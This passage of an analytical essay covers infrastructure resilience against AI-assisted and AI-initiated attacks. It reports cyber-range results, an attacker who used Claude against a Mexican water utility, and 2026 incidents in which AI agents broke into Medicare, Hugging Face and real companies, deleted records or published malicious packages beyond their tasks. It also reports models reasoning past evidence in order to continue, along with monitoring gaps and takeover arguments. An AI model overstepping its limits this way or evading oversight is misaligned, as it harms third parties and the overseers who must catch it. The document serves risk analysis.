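A city can avoid the problem by running its backup on a different operating system with different security software. It then has to pay for two systems and train staff on both, and attackers might find flaws in either one. For a traffic control centre, a backup that uses no computers, such as officers at the main junctions, may be cheaper.

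### Attackers do not choose at random

The formula still treats failures as chance events. For any two backups, the probability of losing both is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. When the failures are independent, the second probability is *q*, or 0.01 in the example.

An attacker tries to maximise the chance that the second backup fails once the first has failed. If the second is a copy of the first, a method that worked on one will probably work on the other. If that chance rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, losing both becomes 90 times as likely as it would be by coincidence. An attacker can also wait until one backup is out of service for maintenance. Drones disabled two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE, a loss that did not require two unlikely accidents to happen at once.

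Past breakdowns are therefore a poor guide to *b* for attacks, just as they are to the probability of an attack. A criminal who wants a quick ransom may lock the main system and never look for the backup, but a state preparing for war has strong reason to look for it.

Differences between backups also help against attackers, because an attacker has to find two methods. Physical distance helps against a truck bomb but does little against someone who has stolen an administrator's password. If one account can switch off both systems, an attacker needs only that account to disable them, so the second system adds no protection against that attack.

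### Do linked networks collapse all at once?

Buldyrev and colleagues proposed the best-known model of how far failures can spread between two networks that depend on each other, as power and communications do. Their paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010, found that very little extra damage can take linked networks from mostly working to total failure.

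The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and the servers that control them. Each station is paired with one server, and neither works without the other. Random damage removes some stations, so their servers fail. This breaks up the server network, and any server cut off from the main cluster stops working. Its station then stops too, which breaks up the power network further. The process repeats until nothing more fails.

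The simplest case shows where the sudden collapse comes from. In a single network, let each node have *k* links on average, placed at random. Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the first damage, and *x* the share still working at the end. A node has no link to the working cluster with probability e^(−*kx*), where e is about 2.718, so

*x* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

With *k* = 4, *x* shrinks gradually as the damage grows, and reaches zero only when 75 percent of the nodes are gone. In the linked pair, a node needs a connection to the main cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network, so the bracket appears twice:

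*x* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kx*))²

Now both networks collapse once the initial damage exceeds about 39 percent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 percent to practically zero, so an operator watching that figure would get little warning.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected hubs helps a single network survive random damage but makes networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to it. A single network survives well because a random failure rarely hits a hub. When two such networks depend on each other, a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network, which easily drops out and causes the hub to fail too.

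These results rest on three strong assumptions. The first is that every node fails as soon as its partner does, so no node has a battery, a generator or a manual mode. The second is that partners are matched at random, although real engineers would give an important power station a reliable connection. The third is that a node works whenever it is connected to the main cluster, however overloaded it is. The first assumption matters most. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), an overview with almost the same title, also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. If few enough nodes do, the collapse becomes gradual again. A later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), describes the same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt failure in tightly linked ones.

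The main reply came from Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2017. They objected that when a power line fails, its current moves at once to other lines, some of them far away, and may overload them, so failures do not pass from neighbour to neighbour like an infection. In their first set of experiments, a grid simulated this way was much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model suggested.

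They then linked simulated grids to communication networks. In all but the most extreme case, more links between the two made large blackouts less likely. With working communications, a control centre can detect an overload and reduce demand before more lines trip. The exception was a design in which losing communications immediately knocked out part of the grid. More links did harm in that design, much as Buldyrev and colleagues would have predicted.

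Korkali and colleagues assume that the control centre receives correct data and responds well to it. An intruder who falsified the readings could use the same link to cause a blackout.

A moderate number of links between networks may be safer than none or many. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses a model based on two linked power grids, in which each network can pass extra load to the other. Adding some links reduced the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 percent, but adding too many increased it again because each grid also received the other's overloads.

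No city has tested these models by letting its networks collapse, and their exact thresholds would not carry over to real networks. The useful part of the disagreement is about what happens when a link fails. A traffic signal that falls back on stored timings loses only the benefit of being connected, which is close to what Korkali and colleagues simulated. A car that stands at a junction until a remote worker answers is closer to a node in Buldyrev's model. A city can find out which kind of system it has by cutting the link on purpose, but it has to do so at a busy hour with the whole fleet on the road. Waymo's cars coped with the dark signals until about five o'clock, so they would have passed a small test on a quiet afternoon.

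## How much does AI help people who attack infrastructure, and those who defend it?

An attacker who wants to disable a system and its backup has to find a way into both, which takes time and skill. AI can supply some of the skill and save much of the time. Researchers measure how much AI helps in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence skills. The most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

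### What models can do in a simulated network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulation of a company's office network. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. In both, the model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Nobody defends either network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

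| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
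| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, but this is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary IT.

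The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The two versions had nine successes in 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, the later one would get six or more of those nine by chance about 18 percent of the time. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had done it before.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the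 second.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is hard to say by how much, because the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and results from the research group METR imply a similar rate for software tasks in general.

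According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing AISI's test The Last Ones by July. AISI therefore needed a harder test.

### A network with no planted way in

Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses put there for the models to find, the newer range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate route for an attacker. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped review its design. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting without any login details. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models did this in every completed run.

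Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of runs on AISI's hardened cyber range at 12, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them. A model with a 78 percent success rate would do that about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for a single fast run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure.

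GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best score on The Last Ones in July, never solved Zero Energy. Better security therefore stopped a strong model but not its successors. The Astra models ran experiments on the network and built their own tools when existing ones failed, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and one standard Windows protection was off. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

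The absence of security staff from the test probably matters most. A security team has plenty of time to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours, if somebody is watching at night. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

But in other ways the test was harder than real life. Zero Energy had no forgotten old computers and no users to make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

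For a city, the biggest gap in these results is that Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment. The Cooling Tower result dates from May, so it comes from an older model than any AISI tested on Zero Energy. The Astra models would probably do better than 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower, since the IT part initially stopped Mythos Preview. It is less clear what they could do to a real water plant, where equipment of different ages has been modified over decades and a wrong command may only trip a safety device.

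### How soon everyone gets these abilities

A company that runs its own model can monitor users and ban those who misuse it. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

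The strongest open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, stalled at about step 11 of The Last Ones. A full-length run with it cost about $46, compared with $85 for the older closed models it matched. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run but did worse.

NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. Attackers who can afford that many don't need a high success rate and can try one utility after another until they find a poorly protected one. AISI's models began with access to the network, so attackers would still have to get into each one first.

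Attackers can sometimes use commercial models instead of waiting for open ones. The person or group that broke into a Mexican water utility used models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to analyse what happened at the utility. Dragos published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

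The attacker got into the utility's business network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program, and improved them when they failed. OpenAI's models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Dragos estimates that the attacker got tools in hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks to develop.

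While exploring, Claude found a server that passed data between the business network and the industrial equipment. It identified the server as a possible route to the water system and rated it a valuable target, though the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control equipment.

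AI made a clear difference in this case, helping an attacker who apparently knew little about water systems reach the last barrier protecting them. But Dragos found only well-known methods, which AI let the attacker use faster. A strong password stopped the attack. A weak one would have let the attacker through with or without AI, so the case might have ended differently if the utility had kept the manufacturer's default password.

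An attacker can also stop a utility without reaching its control equipment. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after ransomware hit its business computers, because it did not know how far the attack had spread.

### Attacks on water and power in the summer of 2026

In August 2026 US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against Siemens controllers, which are common in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the controllers had played a key part in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A fall in pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes.

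Attackers also hit water systems in Minnesota in July. Sabin does not connect the script to any particular town, and some or all of the Minnesota attacks may have involved no AI, so they are not good evidence of what AI can do. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied this kind of controller for years before language models could help them.

Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant around the time the water attacks began, and the plant then shut down for four days. The Telegraph, which broke the story, said the incident did not affect the country's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Nobody has said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, and there is no public evidence that they used AI.

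Experts told Sabin that attackers with AI no longer need to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. In Monterrey, too, AI replaced specialist knowledge. The need for that knowledge had given utilities some protection, because few criminals bothered to learn how a pumping station works.

### Has AI run an attack on infrastructure by itself?

Dragos said in its analysis of the Monterrey case that it had not seen AI compromise infrastructure autonomously. Another security company, Orange Cyberdefense, found no attack run entirely by AI among its cases. Neither finding proves that such attacks don't happen, because each company sees only some incidents and the traces an intruder leaves often don't show whether a person or a model was making the decisions. In Mexico the investigators could tell because they had the attacker's records.

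Dragos says AI gives attackers no new abilities against industrial systems. The claim is more credible because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and a more alarming conclusion would have helped its sales.

NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These attacks use software that connects a model to ordinary hacking tools, so the model can plan a step, check the result and try again. Some caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and NCSC said the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't already do, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

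In November the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lost some online services in an attack that the prime minister said appeared to have been enabled by AI. The department still paid benefits and pensions on time. The government has not named the AI tools or explained how the attackers used them.

The known damage is therefore much smaller than the results on cyber ranges would suggest. Criminals may not yet have the strongest models without safeguards, and even with a model that can take over a network, someone must still want to harm a water system. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals, though highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money, and ransomware is a better way to get it than poisoning or cutting off a town's water. NCSC thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature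 in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

### Turning AI's help into expected harm

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the likelihood and harm of nine kinds of attack. In two of them, a skilled group gets from a facility's office network into its control equipment and sabotages it. One targets small facilities, probably the better match for a regional utility, and the other targets large ones.

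The expected harm per year is

*H* = *N* × *A* × *S* × *D*

where *N* is the number of groups that make this kind of attack, *A* is how many attempts each makes in a year, *S* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success, in dollars. An attack has several steps, and Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker must succeed at all of them. *S* is therefore the product of the chances at each step.

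As an invented example, suppose ten groups each attack two utilities a year, and each successful attack causes $5 million of damage. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 percent chance, then its chance of success, *S*, is 0.5 to the power of 5, or 3.1 percent. The expected harm is about $3.1 million a year, or about $6,000 for each of 500 similar utilities.

Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 12, the attempts to three, and the chance of success at each step to 60 percent. *S* rises to 7.8 percent, and the expected harm rises to about $14 million, or $28,000 per utility. Together, these modest changes multiply the expected harm by 4.5. More than half of that increase (on a multiplicative scale) comes from the higher chance of success at each step, because small gains compound across the steps.

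Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without AI from past incidents, official reports and data from security companies. They then linked each risk factor to an AI model's score on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Experts looked at a task of a given difficulty and estimated, for example, how often attackers would succeed at a certain step if AI could do tasks that hard. Because the experts gave ranges, a computer drew values from those ranges many times and calculated the harm each time, which produced a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

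AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

These estimates rest on weak evidence. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. Language models simulating experts supplied the rest, and one human checked for implausible answers. The estimates for at least one of the two infrastructure scenarios, and possibly both, are therefore language models' guesses about how much language models help. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those from the human experts, but often expected smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed most about these quantities.

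Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can control a pump, so the infrastructure estimates assume that skill at breaking into software carries over to controlling equipment. There are also few past attacks on control equipment to inform the estimates. Counting harm only in dollars makes it hard to include illness or fear. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Today's models are also much stronger than those of 2025.

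The formula still helps a utility see where a defence would be effective. In the invented example, suppose AI makes the first four steps certain to succeed. If the last step, getting from the office network into the control equipment, still has a 50 percent chance of success, so does the whole attack. If the utility cuts that chance to 1 percent, the whole attack succeeds at most 1 percent of the time, however good AI gets at the other steps. The Monterrey attack failed at the last step.

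This assumes that the attacker cannot get around the last step. A maintenance company's direct connection to the pumps would let the attacker bypass that step, and the utility may have forgotten that the connection exists.

### What defenders get from the same models

Defenders can use AI to rehearse attacks. In summer 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had Claude recreate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

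A rehearsal is most useful when a utility can repeat it to learn whether its repairs worked. Staff can fix a weakness in the morning and repeat a three-hour rehearsal of the same attack in the afternoon, but they may manage only one a year if each takes weeks.

PNNL did not time human experts on the same job, so the time saved is an estimate. The researchers had also built tools for Claude beforehand, and it is unclear whether the three hours include that work. When one of these tools failed, Claude reached the same goal with a different known method, and this ability to switch methods would be just as useful to an attacker.

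The model in the trial, Claude Sonnet 4, is now several generations old, and current models would probably do the job better. PNNL runs its simulation for the US government, but a small water company may have neither a realistic simulation of its plant nor anyone to build one.

Defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses in working systems. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Models can search a test copy without the risk of breaking anything people rely on. Utilities rarely have a complete copy of their equipment, so they must search more carefully or miss more.

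Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This makes sense for widely used software, because one repair can protect millions of computers. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need help finding and repairing flaws, so the project's benefit is less certain than the model's danger.

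### Equipment that can't stop for repairs

A software fix protects a utility only once it is running on the utility's equipment. Updating a controller that runs a pump may require stopping the pump, whereas an office computer can install an update and restart overnight. The utility also has to check first that the new software works with everything connected to the controller. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous operation, limited time for testing and old equipment among the conditions that security research often overlooks. Some controllers are so old that their manufacturers no longer issue fixes for them.

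If a water plant can stop its main pumps only once every six months, a fix released at a random time waits three months on average to be installed, and sometimes almost six. If AI cuts the time the manufacturer needs to find and fix a flaw from 60 days to five, the average total delay falls only from about 150 days to 95. AI does not shorten the wait for the next shutdown, which makes up most of the delay.

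Attackers can also learn of a flaw when its repair is published. The faster AI can help them work out how to exploit it, the more of those three months the plant spends exposed. Finding more flaws can leave the plant more exposed for a while, because each repair adds to a list that its staff can work through only twice a year.

NCSC now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. This is unrealistic for most industrial equipment, and rushed updates can cause outages, as they did at some organisations in November 2026. NCSC also advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-connected systems that can't be repaired or monitored, which is more practical for utilities.

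Taking a controller offline here means making it unreachable from the internet. The pump keeps running, but staff lose remote access, so a utility with 60 pumping stations may need to send someone out to change a setting, perhaps at night. The utility could instead keep remote access but make everyone sign in through a protected connection, which takes less staff time but adds another system to maintain. Either option reduces the risk from undiscovered flaws, which nobody can repair yet.

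Large power companies can pay for this more easily than small water utilities. Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys told Sabin that cuts to federal cyber security resources and uncertainty about grants leave American communities more vulnerable.

### Who gains, and for how long?

Organisations that can update their software within hours, such as cloud companies, have the best chance of gaining from AI. They know their own systems, can search their own code before attackers do, and can use the strongest models months before similar ones are free to download. If they repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them, they may gain an advantage over attackers within a year or two. The Zero Energy result suggests that they can't rely on this yet, since the models broke into a carefully designed network without needing a known flaw in the plan.

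Utilities are in a worse position. An open model with Astra's skills will probably arrive in 2027, and many controllers now in use will still be running in the 2030s. A head start of four to seven months gives a utility time for one planned shutdown, or at best two. For the next few years, AI will therefore probably help attackers more than it helps utilities with exposed or outdated equipment. Attempts may increase more than serious damage, because the attacks of 2026 mostly caused brief disruption and few attackers want to sabotage a water supply.

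How long this lasts depends more on the utilities than on AI. Replacing every old controller could take 20 years, but finding and disconnecting the ones reachable from the internet should take months. A state preparing for war would still look for other ways in, and it already has skilled people to do so. Less capable attackers, who gain the most new knowledge from AI in a case like Monterrey, would more often have to give up or choose an easier target.

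## Could an AI system harm infrastructure without being told to?

In Monterrey a person chose the victim, and AI did much of the work. An AI agent could also harm a city when nobody has chosen a victim. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- The system can reach live equipment, such as a pump controller or a signal cabinet.
- It has the skill to operate or disable that equipment.
- It has a reason, which may be anything from a task it pursues too far to a goal of its own.
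- Nobody stops it in time.

To harm infrastructure without being told to, an AI system would need a reason, enough skill, access to the equipment and a way to avoid being stopped. A city that could reliably prevent any one of these would be safe from this kind of harm. But the four conditions are not independent, because a more skilled system also finds more ways to reach equipment and is harder to stop. Suppose each condition holds in one case out of ten. If they were independent, all four would hold in one case out of 10,000. If greater skill raised the chances of the three conditions other than having a reason to one in two each, harm would become 125 times as likely.

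### What AI agents broke into in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several intrusions that nobody had ordered. The two OpenAI cases below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The four Claude cases come from an assessment Anthropic published in September.

| System | Its task | What it reached | How its developer found out |
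|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, June | Research on medical spending | Non-public files on an Australian Medicare server | Review of past runs, by 12 August |
| OpenAI agent, disclosed in July | Security test | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | After others had contained the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise | A public software library, computers that used it, a security company's database | Search of old records in July |
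| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking exercise | A real company's user data | Same search |
| Internal Anthropic research model | Hacking exercise | Unrelated organisations' accounts | Same search |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Hacking exercise | Other organisations' systems | Second search in August |

The Medicare case is the most relevant to a city because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and the agent was looking for statistics. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then tried a Medicare statistics portal, which refused some of its requests, and found a way in without an account. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

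OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That is fair, but the test file is worrying because an agent that can write to a server may be able to change the data on it, and a city relies on correct data.

The Claude models were told to attack, but only a fictional target. Each had to find a piece of secret information on a particular machine and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

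Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the repository where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent all such behaviour. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

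### Did any of them touch operational equipment?

These agents got into accounts, databases, files and web servers. No published report describes one reaching a pump, a signal or any other operational technology.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents were looking for statistics, secret files and good test scores, which are stored on ordinary IT systems. They had no reason to look for equipment such as pumps. An agent told to shorten delays on a main road would look at the computers that set the traffic signals. Cities are starting to buy AI products that produce signal timings, and the owner gives the product a path to the equipment, so it does not have to break in.

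An AI agent could also get access to infrastructure from a human attacker. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a state with a foothold in food or water systems could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent there. Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years without any visible disruption. If its operators handed that access to an agent, avoiding disruption would depend on the agent following its orders.

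The best models can take over a carefully secured office network in a simulation, but there is much less evidence that they can do the same to industrial equipment. An agent needs less skill to do damage by accident than on purpose. Staff at Rogers, for example, were trying to improve a national network when they removed one filter and shut the network down.

### From an overdone task to a goal of its own

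In the mildest example of an agent going too far, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out class at an Australian gym, and it used a security flaw to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

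Anthropic believes Claude is unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told it to conduct a cyberattack. The gym and Medicare cases are evidence against assuming the same of AI agents in general, because both started from harmless requests. The Medicare agent, however, lacked the safeguards of a public product.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developer did not intend. It found that they were willing to do harm to finish the task (recklessness) and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue (biased reasoning).

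To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model stopped by itself in its original run once it realised that the systems were real, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

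Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation. It is also judging its own products, though it has given the research group METR wide access to investigate independently.

Even rare misbehaviour can cause incidents if agents carry out enough tasks. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 runs found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A city whose agents carried out 1,000 tasks a day would reach 23,500 tasks in less than a month. The city's rate could be much lower, since its agents would not be told to hack, or higher, because many of the 141,000 runs may never have had an internet connection.

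None of this requires a goal beyond the task, and Anthropic found no sign of one in its incidents. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks such goals could develop. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing them sometimes only makes the cheating cleverer. Wiblin (2026) summarises his argument in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, which also contains the lectures Christiano gave in Toronto in November.

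Christiano thinks the Hugging Face intrusion was close to how a takeover attempt would unfold. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. Those are large gaps, and it is hard to tell how quickly a model could close them.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that AI far more capable than humans would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. The usual reasoning is that a system can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if nobody switches it off, so a capable system could come to resist its operators without hating them. The incidents of 2026 do not test this claim, because each agent involved was still working on its assigned task.

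### How long it took anyone to notice

OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened and told the Australian government 29 days after that. It wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff there did not see the message for a day and a half. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, almost three months after the breach.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident from January. Its first search missed a set of runs with internet access, an omission the company noticed in August while gathering records to share with METR. It widened the search to 481 million records only after finding the incident in those runs, and found no other case as serious. Each run in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to intervene if anyone had been watching.

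iTnews reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack at Hugging Face only well after it had been contained, when the FBI already knew. An agent's developer may therefore be the last to learn what the agent has done, so a city should not count on the developer for a warning.

Developers have since improved their monitoring. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour and that the safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. However, one of its new tools for reviewing completed runs would have missed the Mythos 5 case, and its pre-release tests did not predict the problem.

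A wrong command to a pump can change the water pressure within minutes, so a review the next morning would be too late. The best protection at that speed is a simple device beside the equipment. The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet, for example, works the same way whether a bad command came from a tired engineer, a criminal or an AI agent. It would not block a terrible timing plan that its rules allow. Such devices must also be out of intruders' reach, and some are not. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia got into the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and only an unexpected shutdown prevented a possible disaster, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*.

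Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that infrastructure operators should treat the 2026 incidents as near-misses. His company sells security to those operators, but the comparison is reasonable. Aviation investigates near-misses because the same mistake could cause a collision if the aircraft were in different positions. Likewise, the next AI agent might cause harm simply because it is looking for something different.

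### Would an AI spare the power it runs on?

AI needs electricity, cooling and working data centres, so some people conclude that a system clever enough to attack a power grid would also realise that it was switching itself off. The argument has some force, because an AI with long-term plans would lose a great deal by destroying the grid, chip factories and repair crews it depends on, at least until it could manage without people.

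An AI system might not need any particular grid. Companies already run copies of the same model in many data centres, so a blackout in one city would barely affect a widely copied system. Even the local copies might keep running on backup generators. In a long blackout, the city's traffic lights would go out well before the servers did. When Virginia's data centres left the grid in 2024, many ran on their own generators for hours.

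The argument also covers only part of what a city depends on. A data centre can run while the airport is closed, and many data centres don't need the city's water.

A hostile AI might also prefer controlling infrastructure to destroying it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, in his second lecture, listed commandeering robots and other infrastructure among the things more powerful systems could do. A working grid is useful both as a source of power and as a threat. On this view, an AI's dependence on electricity gives it a reason to protect the supply from people who want to cut it.

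An AI system could harm infrastructure by accident, without any motive. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a self-spreading program that infected a tenth of the internet in under a day (MalwareTech, *Machine Speed is a lie*, 2026). He apparently had not meant to disable anything. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was aimed at Ukraine but spread to many other countries and caused about $10 billion of damage. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case is an accidental, runaway attack of this kind involving AI, with ambulances turning back and shops unable to take payments.

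The argument from dependence is therefore most convincing for an AI that plans for its own survival, and there is little evidence so far that such an AI exists. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task may never take into account which power station supplies its server.

### Switching off a data centre that the city also uses

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* recounts policymakers asking its author that question. Staff can usually stop one misbehaving agent in a known account by ending its session and blocking the account, and they lose only the work it was doing.

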